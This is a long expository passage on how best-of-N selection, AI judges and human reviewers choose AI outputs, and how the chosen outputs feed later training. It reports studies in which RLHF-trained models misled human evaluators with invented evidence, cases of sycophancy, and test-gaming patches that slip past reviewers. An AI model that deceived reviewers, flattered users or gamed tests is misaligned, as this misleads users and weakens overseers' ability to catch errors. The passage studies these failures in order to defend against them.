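Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describes a unanimous rule that works in the other direction, by making it harder to flag an output. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI judges to flag poor output for its analysts, but most of the flags had become false alarms. The company began requiring repeated runs of a judge to agree before a flag counted. It also chose a suitable model for each judge and softened the rubrics. These changes cut false flags by 99% and raised the share of flags that were real from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught every case in an artificial set of very serious failures.

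MagicSchool's rule suits monitoring, where false alarms waste the analysts' time. It would be risky for a selector that has to keep bad candidates out, because a bad candidate would need to get past only one of the runs. The test set also provides little evidence about moderate failures, where the runs are more likely to disagree.

### AI reviews against expert reviews

Despite these biases, current models can be very good at finding faults. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 scholarly papers. The human reviewers were well-paid experts chosen for each paper, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the human review of their paper as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once in each of two set-ups, so the result did not depend on picking the best of several reviews.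 In one set-up it had the same instructions as the human reviewers, and in the other it had a purpose-built prompt and web search.

The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. The study used several of the safeguards described above. The main judge, GPT-5.5, came from a different model family than the reviewer and decided which topics applied to each paper before it saw the reviews. To test whether style determined the result, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They had former journal editors judge a sample of pairs without knowing who wrote which review. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

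A study that used only human judges gave more mixed results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with that reviewer.

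However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. They often misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of material spread over long files, or exaggerated minor problems. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained about nine. This limit may have raised the AI reviewers' scores by letting them leave out weaker criticisms.

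The two studies differ on which side makes more errors. King and Worthington used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but Kim and colleagues had specialists decide whether each criticism was correct. An overseer who needs to know a judge's error rate in a technical field should still have specialists check a sample.

The *Nature* study gives another reason to doubt large panels. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues no human reviewer had mentioned. Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people therefore brings more new information than adding a third AI reviewer to two others.

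Finding faults in one piece of work is a different task from ranking several. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, revisions based on AI reviews improved papers, especially the weaker ones, but the same system's scores unfairly favoured AI-written work. It can be sensible to ask the judge for specific criticisms of every candidate, check those that would change the choice, and give its overall ranking less weight. People can also manipulate AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a survey of 230 publications and institutional records.

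### How Netflix maintains a judge

Netflix uses AI judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title, such as the title's similarity to a film the viewer has watched. In experiments that showed these explanations to members, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands a week, too many for people to read. Netflix described the procedure in a blog post of 14 October 2026, and the paper by Kong and colleagues gives the details.

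1. *People write the criteria.* Netflix's writing experts defined what an explanation must do and wrote guidelines for human raters. The raters labelled about 900 examples as pass or fail, and gave a reason for every fail. Slightly more than half were fails, far more than in ordinary output, so that there were enough bad examples to test the judges on.
2. *Netflix tunes the rubric, not the model.* There is one judge for each of three essential criteria. Another language model rewrites a judge's rubric when its verdicts differ from the raters', or when it correctly rejects an explanation for the wrong reason. In choosing a rubric, Netflix gives the share of bad explanations caught three times the weight of the share of good ones passed.
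3. *The judges act as a gate.* If an explanation fails, the generator receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops an explanation that still fails, because a missing explanation does less harm than a bad one. More than 75% eventually passed.
4. *People regrade a sample every week.* At least three raters label each of about 300 explanations. The sample covers those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles.
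5. *A person approves every change to a rubric.* If a judge's performance drifts too far from that of the raters, Netflix tunes the rubric again. Someone reviews the new version before it goes live, and the old one remains available.

Two parts of this procedure are especially useful for other selection steps. Including the dropped explanations shows how many good candidates the judges reject, which the published ones alone can't show. Sampling the revised explanations separately can reveal whether the generator is fixing faults or just learning to satisfy the judge.

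To test for drift, Netflix scores each judge and each individual rater against the raters' majority verdict, and raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This allows for difficult weeks, when people disagree more, but it also lets one careless rater lower the standard. If three raters score 90%, 88% and 86%, the judge needs at least 84%, but if they score 90%, 85% and 65%, it needs only about 54%. A fixed minimum alongside the moving one would prevent this.

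A sample of 300 is also small for measuring the errors that matter most. If the raters find 30 bad explanations in it and the judge caught 24 of them, its catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 14 points. Combining samples from several weeks would make a gradual decline easier to see.

During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, no judge fell below the limit, so Netflix has not yet had to retune a live rubric because of drift. Members who saw explanations watched slightly more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, but this comparison doesn't show how much the judges contributed.

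The weekly reading also revealed problems that the agreement scores did not show. According to a summary of Netflix's post in FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), some explanations satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". Others met every criterion but read like a heap of words. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, which changes both the raters' instructions and the judges' rubrics. A fault in the guidelines can therefore leave judges and raters in full agreement about a bad explanation.

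## People as selectors, and as reviewers of what has been selected

People supply the preferences that reward models learn and the verdicts that teams use to check AI judges. They also make many selections themselves, such as when a developer takes one of four patches or a user keeps the fifth answer. Another person then often has to approve the result. If both people respond to the same surface features, the approval adds little protection.

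### What people's choices reward

Most people who compare two AI answers cannot check every fact in them, so they judge partly by what they can see at once. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven public collections of choices between AI answers. Their software identified how paired answers differed, then estimated which differences were associated with winning, after controlling for length. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, the win rate was 19 percentage points higher for answers with headings, lists and bold text, and 31 points lower for refusals. In another collection, it was 14 points lower for answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and in a third, it was 12 points higher for optimistic answers that left out criticism.

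People's preferences varied between collections. Definitive answers did better on Reddit, but answers that asserted definite opinions did worse in a collection called PRISM. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with one right answer, so their figures do not show that people prefer polish to correctness.

Correcting for polish afterwards is hard. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from a French government website similar to LMArena. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, the difference between an even contest and a 53 to 47 split. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking. But comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. A longer answer may win because it is more complete,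 in which case adjusting for length removes a real difference in quality.

A mild preference has a limited effect when people choose outputs directly. Suppose half of all candidates have headings and bold text, and these win 60% of comparisons with equally good plain ones. In a simple model where each candidate's chance of being chosen is proportional to its appeal, people would choose a formatted candidate from 58% of pools of four, and from no more than 60% however large the pools are. A reward model that learns this preference and always picks the highest-scoring candidate would choose a formatted one from 94% of the same pools of four. Turning votes into a score can therefore make selection far more biased than the voters were.

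An average preference of 60% for formatting can also come from six people who always prefer it and four who never do. Asking each picker to repeat some choices a few weeks later, in a different order, shows how stable their preferences are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded preferences are not stable. In its experiments, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

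#### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred assertive outputs and that their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. A person with this preference may discard candidates whose hedges would have warned the next reviewer, although hedges help much only when they are well placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the AI statements that were wrong, and people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty had no significant effect, and nearly a third of them fell on correct statements.

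#### Agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

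Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version. The accurate version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.7 out of 5 for respect, against 4.5 for the most sycophantic. However, the ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed.

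Additional flattery brought no benefit in that study, since the version without special instructions did about as well as the sycophantic ones. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that people rated moderately supportive replies higher than critical ones, but that ratings fell for heavy flattery. Using an AI judge instead of a person may worsen this bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people preferred the sycophantic answer about half the time, while AI judges preferred it 75–85% of the time.

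### When a recommendation comes first

Many tools recommend a winner before the person chooses, as Cursor's first judge did with a thumbs-up icon. No published experiment seems to have tested how such a mark affects a choice among AI candidates. The closest evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts made one estimate on their own and another with an AI's suggestion in view. In the second estimate, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the AI's, and the AI's influence appeared to grow under time pressure.

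A recommendation may also discourage people from rejecting the whole pool. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that just having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. The effect persisted when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned money. For a picker, withholding an answer means choosing none of the candidates, so the screen should show "none of these" as prominently as the candidates.

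A team can measure how much an AI judge's recommendation influences the picker by recording the picker's own choice first, a design that *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) uses for a different task. Suppose the picker's first choice matches the judge's in 40 of 100 tasks, and the picker then switches to the judge's choice in 30 of the other 60. The final agreement of 70% overstates the picker's independent agreement with the judge, which was only 40%. The team would then need to check whether the 30 switches improved the results. This method suits an occasional sample, because reading every candidate before seeing the recommendation takes up much of the time the judge was supposed to save.

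### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release it. OpenAI was choosing among versions of a model, not among outputs for one task, but the case shows what can happen when user approval decides the choice.

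OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company followed the user signals and later described this as "the wrong call".

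User ratings probably influenced the outcome twice. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used to train the update, and it believes this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in such a trial, so the trial was a poor way to discover the problem. The expert testers applied a broader standard and noticed that something was wrong.

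OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. The drawback is that a few people's impressions can delay an update that is fine. It would be reasonable to treat an unexplained doubt as a reason to run a targeted test before release, without giving every tester a veto.

### How selection changes a reviewer's catch rate

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects. It depends on the reviewer's skill and the kinds of flaws in the outputs. Suppose 4% of candidates have obvious flaws, which a reviewer always catches, and another 1% have well-hidden flaws, which the reviewer never catches. On ordinary outputs, the reviewer catches 4 out of 5 flawed ones, a catch rate of 80%.

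Now a selector picks one of 20 candidates before the reviewer sees anything, and it always ranks hidden flaws first.

1. The chance that a pool contains at least one hidden flaw is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. The selector then picks it, so 18% of chosen outputs have a hidden flaw.
2. In the other 82% of pools no candidate has a hidden flaw, and 4 in every 99 candidates have a plain one. Plain flaws therefore appear in 0.82 × 4/99, or 3.3%, of chosen outputs.
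3. The reviewer catches the 3.3% and misses the 18%, so the catch rate is 3.3/21.5, or about 15%.

The share of approved outputs that are flawed has risen from 1% to 19%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before and still catches every plain flaw. The change would even look like a slight improvement on a dashboard, because the reviewer now refuses 3.3% of outputs instead of 4%.

The result depends on how the selector treats each kind of flaw. The table shows three possibilities for N = 20.

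| How the selector ranks candidates | Chosen outputs with a plain flaw | Chosen outputs with a hidden flaw | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both kinds of flaw | 4% | 1% | 80% |
| Puts plain flaws last, ignores hidden ones | practically 0% | 1% | practically 0% |
| Puts hidden flaws first, ignores plain ones | 3.3% | 18% | 15% |

The catch rate in the table is lowest with a useful selector, because the selector has already removed the obvious flaws. The approved outputs are no worse than without it. An overseer should therefore not judge a reviewer or a selector by the catch rate alone. The share of approved outputs that are flawed matters more, and estimating it requires checking a sample more slowly and thoroughly.

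A selector will favour outputs with hidden flaws when those flaws improve the score. An invented statistic can make an argument look well supported, and a test that reruns until it passes can make a patch look reliable. The danger is greatest when the selector and the reviewer look for the same signs of quality, because the features that got an output selected will also reassure the reviewer.

### Experiments with misled reviewers

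In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people could still spot a model's mistakes after training had rewarded it for winning human approval. Thirty-five people with relevant experience had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. None knew whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

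| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more correct. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before the training, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

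The experiment is only indirect evidence about selection, because many rounds of training can make a very rare trick common, whereas best-of-N can multiply its rate by at most N. The percentages therefore do not apply to selection, but the direction of the effect probably does, because a selector using the same reward would also favor convincing mistakes whenever a pool contained them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness, and these models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that, for selection too, the choice of criterion matters more than optimization itself.

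In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of selection. A judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story the judge could not read. In *consultancy*, one AI with access to the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In *debate*, two copies of the AI argued for opposite answers. For each argument, the system generated N candidates, up to 32 for some models, and another model picked the most persuasive.

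Stronger selection made judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. In consultancy, which has a single adviser, selection strengthened the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones, whereas in debate the debater defending the right answer gained more. Debaters could quote the story through a tool that verified each quotation, and accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues allowed arguments without quotations. The benefit may therefore disappear where a reviewer has no evidence to check.

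The judges in those comparisons were AI models. Khan and colleagues tested people only with arguments picked from 16 candidates, so the human results do not show the effect of choosing from more. People chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Ordinary review is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the reviewer sees one output and often the AI's own explanation of why it is right. But most real generators are right more than half of the time, which makes their advice safer to accept than the consultant's.

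*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large study of people and selection. In it, AI models discussed political issues with British adults, and in some conversations a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at every turn. With two open models, this moved people's opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the average extra shift in opinion was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose from.

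The participants were not looking for errors, and the false claims may not be what persuaded them. The selected replies from the open models contained more claims of all kinds, and telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. There still seems to be no experiment that varies the number of candidates and asks people to find mistakes in the chosen outputs. Until then, an organisation that relies on human review has to measure how well its own reviewers find mistakes.

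### Protecting the reviewer

#### A separate criterion

The strongest protection is a reviewer who checks something that the selector did not. In the worked example where hidden flaws come first, giving the reviewer a new check that finds half of the hidden flaws raises the catch rate from 15% to 58% and lowers the flawed share of approved outputs from 19% to 10%.

The AI judge chose the login repair by reading the patches, so the colleague should run the test as well as read the winning patch. The test used to fail one time in ten, so if the fault is still there, 50 runs with any automatic retries switched off would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. A patch that adds a half-second wait might pass all 50 runs on a fast computer, so it is worth repeating them on a slow or busy one.

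Having a person review an AI judge's choice is enough to make the check partly independent, because people and AI reviewers tend to object to different parts of a paper, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found. A separate check takes time and may need other skills or equipment. It also stops being independent if the team adjusts the selector until the reviewer stops rejecting its choices.

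#### Knowing N and the criterion

It takes almost no effort to tell the reviewer how many candidates there were and how the selector chose among them. A reviewer who knows that a patch is the shortest of 20 that passed the tests can look for cases it leaves out. The reviewer can also use the number of candidates to judge how much selection may have raised the chance of a rare fault.

The information could have the opposite effect if reviewers take "best of 20" as a mark of quality. The pathology experts' estimates moved strongly towards the AI's, so it is safer to withhold the winner's score and the judge's praise until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The reviewer can then read them and change the verdict, and the log will contain both verdicts.

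#### Showing some rejects

One useful reject is the highest-ranked candidate that takes a different approach. A colleague who sees the half-second wait beside the lock has an obvious reason to ask what causes the failure. The advantage of debate over consultancy supports this indirectly, because the judges in a debate also saw the best case for the alternative. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that offering several recommendations can reduce the bias of offering only one. A reject drawn at random is also useful because it shows what the generator usually produces.

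Each rejected candidate shown to a reviewer adds reading time. A reviewer who is allowed to approve a rejected candidate instead of the winner also becomes a second selector, and the replacement needs its own review. Showing two or three rejected candidates on a sample of tasks, or on every high-stakes task, may be enough.

#### Testing reviewers on selected outputs

Many organisations test reviewers by planting known mistakes. If the mistakes are invented or taken from ordinary outputs, the test will measure something like the 80% in the worked example. The test will measure the 15% only if the planted mistakes come from outputs that were chosen in a real selection.

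A team can measure a reviewer's catch rate by putting 20 flawed winners into the reviewer's normal queue, with a block that prevents their release. To find these, the team runs its usual generator and selector on past tasks and has experts examine the winners without a time limit. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would catch about 16 of the 20, and one with a rate of 15% would catch about three. At the rates in the example, the experts would have to examine about 90 winners to find 20 flawed ones, which is the most laborious part of the test. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed also makes the test useful as training. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes such feedback for people who draw boxes around objects in images.

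An alternative that takes less work is to have experts closely examine 30 outputs that the reviewer has already approved. If 19% of approved outputs are flawed, the experts will find about six. If only 1% are, they will probably find none.

#### Limits on resubmission, and time to decide

A cap on resubmissions gives bad versions fewer chances to get through, but it also means abandoning some good work that had a fixable fault. A reasonable rule is to allow one or two corrections in response to specific objections, then send the task to a person who can see every earlier version and why it was rejected.

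Reviewers also need an alternative to approving or refusing. Khan and colleagues asked their human judges how confident they were. In debates where judges did not question the debaters, the judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The other 35% of questions would need a second reviewer or more time. A team that adds an "unsure" button should plan for that work, or reviewers under time pressure will stop using the button.

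## When the chosen outputs train or steer the next system

When a developer trains a model on the chosen outputs, the model's weights come to reflect the selector's preferences, which remain even if the selection step is switched off. Developers may use these outputs as training examples, or train a model to imitate its own best-of-N output. People can unintentionally have the same effect by publishing only the outputs they like, which later models then learn from. Selection can also have lasting effects without training, when a system rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score best.

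### Training on the winners

In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, a model generates several candidates for each task, a check discards those that fail, and the developer trains a model on the rest. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the use of this method for a model that interprets images and plans physical actions.

1. The developers train a first version with reinforcement learning. This version then writes four candidate answers, with reasoning, to each question in a large collection.
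2. Three filters follow. The final answer must pass the same reward function that the reinforcement learning used. An AI critic rejects reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or not grounded in the image. The developers also favour questions on which the remaining candidates agree.
3. About a million examples remain. The developers mix them with examples that contain only an answer, and train on both. They start from an earlier, pretrained model instead of the one that wrote the examples, to avoid carrying over its narrow habits.
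4. They run this cycle once, then apply more reinforcement learning.

If the reward function accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to produce it in step 1, and the first filter keeps it in step 2. User ratings influenced OpenAI's sycophantic update twice in much the same way. A test suite has this problem too, since a team that trained on the passing patches from the login repair would include the one that only reruns the failing test.

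Developers often use the selected outputs to train a different model from the one that wrote them. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks, then used 40,820 successful runs to train the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A flaw that the tests miss can therefore pass from one developer's model to another's.

AI agents also set up such selection steps themselves. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to train small models, and one agent, running on GLM-5.2, put a model through three rounds of rejection sampling on school mathematics. An overseer listing selection steps should therefore read the training scripts that agents write.

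Rejection sampling may bring little benefit to a capable model. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), leaving out the rejection-sampling stage reduced performance by 5.7 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters, but by only 0.8 for one with 27 billion.

### Imitating best-of-N

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models so that a single output resembles the best of N outputs from the original model. This avoids generating N candidates for every request. It also removes the visible selection step, so the product's logs show one output per request and no rejected candidates, although the reward model still influences every answer.

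*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round of training a model to imitate best-of-N outputs can make it at most as good as best-of-N from the starting model. To go further, developers repeat the process, using best-of-N outputs from the newly trained model each time. A related method keeps best-of-N in the product and trains the model to do well under that selection. The model then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, so testing single outputs could give a very inaccurate measure of the product's performance.

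### How a trait compounds

Suppose a trait appears in 10% of a model's outputs, and an output with the trait always beats one without it. Under best-of-4, a winner lacks the trait only if all four candidates lack it, so 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, of winners have it. A model trained on those winners starts the next round at 34%, and two more rounds raise the rate to 81% and then 99.9%. Three rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as a single best-of-64, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

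Repeated selection can quickly make a rare trait common. A trick that starts in one output in 1,000 and always beats outputs without it reaches 6% of outputs after three rounds and 98% after six.

The calculation assumes that outputs with the trait always win, that the trait is equally likely on every task, that each new model reproduces the mix of winners exactly, and that the training data contain only winners. If the 10% came from one task in ten where every candidate had the trait, selection could not change the figure. The table shows what happens when the first or last assumption fails. A "slight preference" means that outputs with the trait win 60% of comparisons with otherwise equal ones.

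| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only, trait always wins | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Winners only, slight preference | 13% | 17% | 21% | 100% |
| Half winners, half unselected outputs of the current model | 22% | 43% | 66% | 100% |
| Half winners, half unselected outputs of the original model | 22% | 37% | 47% | 52% |

The last two rows again assume that the trait always wins. Mixing in unselected outputs from the current model only slows the trait's spread, because the trait becomes more common in those outputs each round. Mixing in data from a fixed source stops the spread at a level that depends on the proportions. To keep the trait below 20% permanently in this example, winners could make up only about a fifth of the training data.

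Human writing can serve as the fixed source. *GLM-5* (2026) adds expert-written answers during training because optimizing on model-written text alone tends to produce wordy, formulaic answers. But human text dilutes a trait only if the trait is rarer in it than in model-written text, so it may do little against a fault that people share.

### When people publish only what they like

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users can enlarge their favourites. The research dataset JourneyDB collected the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices even though no developer designed a selection step. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeatedly retraining a model on such choices shifts its outputs towards what users prefer.

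In their mathematical model, a person sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's chance of being picked proportional to e^r, where r is its appeal. The "slight preference" row above follows this rule, with an e^r of 1.5 for outputs with the trait and 1 for the others. When the training data consist only of chosen outputs, the average of e^r rises every round, and faster when the outputs differ more in appeal. In the end, the only outputs left are the most appealing ones the first model could produce, in their original proportions to one another.

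The proof assumes that everyone has the same fixed taste, that appeal has an upper limit, that the first model sometimes produces the most appealing outputs, and that each new model learns its data perfectly.

Ferbach and colleagues also cover training that adds reference data in every round, either real data or the first model's outputs. Average appeal still ends up above its starting level. But the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates people choose from. With four candidates, that threshold is 25%. At a share of 20%, no output can become more than four times as likely as in the reference data. Above 25% the theorem gives no limit, though the model may still settle, as in the last row of the table.

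The experiments used small pictures in ten classes, and a program made the choices in place of people. When the program preferred aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. In a second test, the program preferred any picture that a classifier recognized with confidence, whatever the class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A selector can therefore shift the content of the data even when its criterion is not about content. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal.

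Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, relax the earlier assumption of fixed taste by letting users' preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them. Without reference data, any output can crowd out the rest if it starts with a large enough advantage, and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same stable state wherever they start.

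Reference data protect less well against people who deliberately choose bad outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not prevent the damage they cause. None of these results predicts how fast models trained on the web will change, because web data come from many models and from people with different tastes.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

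A system can steer itself by selecting among its outputs, without any change to its weights. Hu and Tang, who measured the winner's curse in single batches of instructions, also followed complete loops of this kind.

1. A small Qwen model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions by type.
2. It reads the current instruction and four examples of failures, then writes four new versions.
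3. Each version answers the same *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 questions.
4. If the best new version scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction. The loop then repeats, for about 20 rounds, with the same selection set.

Hu and Tang scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each arrangement eight times. The table gives averages in percentage points.

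| Questions in the selection set | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated gain, changes accepted in the first round | 9.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, as predicted from the winner's curse | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Overstated total gain, rounds 11–20 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 1.7 |

The first row covers 72 accepted changes. The prediction is accurate on average but not for each task. With 16 questions, for instance, the overstatement on messages to a bank was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0. The total overstatement is larger than in the first round because the loop keeps picking changes that happen to suit the same few questions.

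Most of these runs used Qwen models from 2024 and very simple starting instructions, but the problem also occurs in other setups. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, was also tested starting from its own best program, with 16 questions to select on. Its reported gains were 25.0 points on both tasks, while the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

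#### Lock-in

Reusing the questions has a second effect, which Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. Suppose the current instruction is right 70% of the time but was lucky on the selection set and scored 13 out of 16 (81%). A new version that is right 75% of the time would typically score 12 and lose, although it is better. New versions are therefore compared against an inflated score. This also keeps out harmful changes, which matters because only 4–39% of the rewrites after the first improved on the current instruction.

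Changes accepted later in a run overstated their gains less than the winner's curse alone would predict, which fits this explanation, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In the one case where they drew new questions every round, the final gain was no higher.

#### Stricter rules for accepting a change

The rule in step 4 is *greedy*, because it accepts any improvement in the score. Hu and Tang compared it with three stricter rules.

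| Rule | Accepts the best new version if | True gain compared with greedy, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Select, then confirm | It wins on one half of the questions and also beats the current instruction on the other half | 1.6 points lower, standard error 1.2 |
| Bayesian gate | Its expected true gain, estimated with figures from a pilot, is positive | 2.1 points lower, standard error 1.1 |
| McNemar test | Its lead is statistically significant | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower for two models sorting questions |

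None of the three beat the greedy rule over whole runs, and the first two differences could be due to chance. The significance test was so strict that it blocked most of the available improvement. A larger selection set worked better on the question-sorting task, where going from 16 to 256 questions raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference on school mathematics, where no rule gained more than 3.1 points. An overseer should therefore not expect a stricter acceptance rule to make up for a small selection set.

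### Before the chosen outputs go into training

#### Compare the winners with the pool

Selecting only correct outputs for training can unintentionally remove many examples of hard problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, had a small model write 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, then trained it on the correct ones. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples, or 7%, and five problems supplied none. The training did not improve the model's accuracy on hard test problems, whereas reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised it from 29% to 58%. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts.

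In *CacheRL* (2026), the selected examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. A model trained only on the selected examples used tools in 52% of cases, down from 83%, and mixing in the original data restored tool use. The score used to select examples may not have caused the shift toward fewer calls, because an earlier filter had already excluded tasks with more than five. The selected examples should therefore be compared with the pool before any filtering.

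Computers can measure length, tool calls, refusals and task difficulty across the whole dataset, but people have to read samples to find less obvious traits. Reading 100 winners and 100 random candidates is enough to notice a trait that appears in 10% of the candidates and 34% of the winners. Noticing a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,000 of each, yet over many rounds a rise that small can matter just as much. From the second round on, the team should also compare the winners with the original model's outputs, because the current pool already reflects earlier selection.

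If the selected outputs leave out too much, the team can limit how many it keeps per task, add unselected data from a fixed source, or use parts of the rejected outputs. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) kept failed coding attempts in the training data but had an AI critic mark the faulty steps. The model saw those steps but did not learn to imitate them. The critic is also a selector, and it can make errors. The rate of solved problems rose by 3.7% with this method, compared with 2.4% when they discarded the failed attempts.

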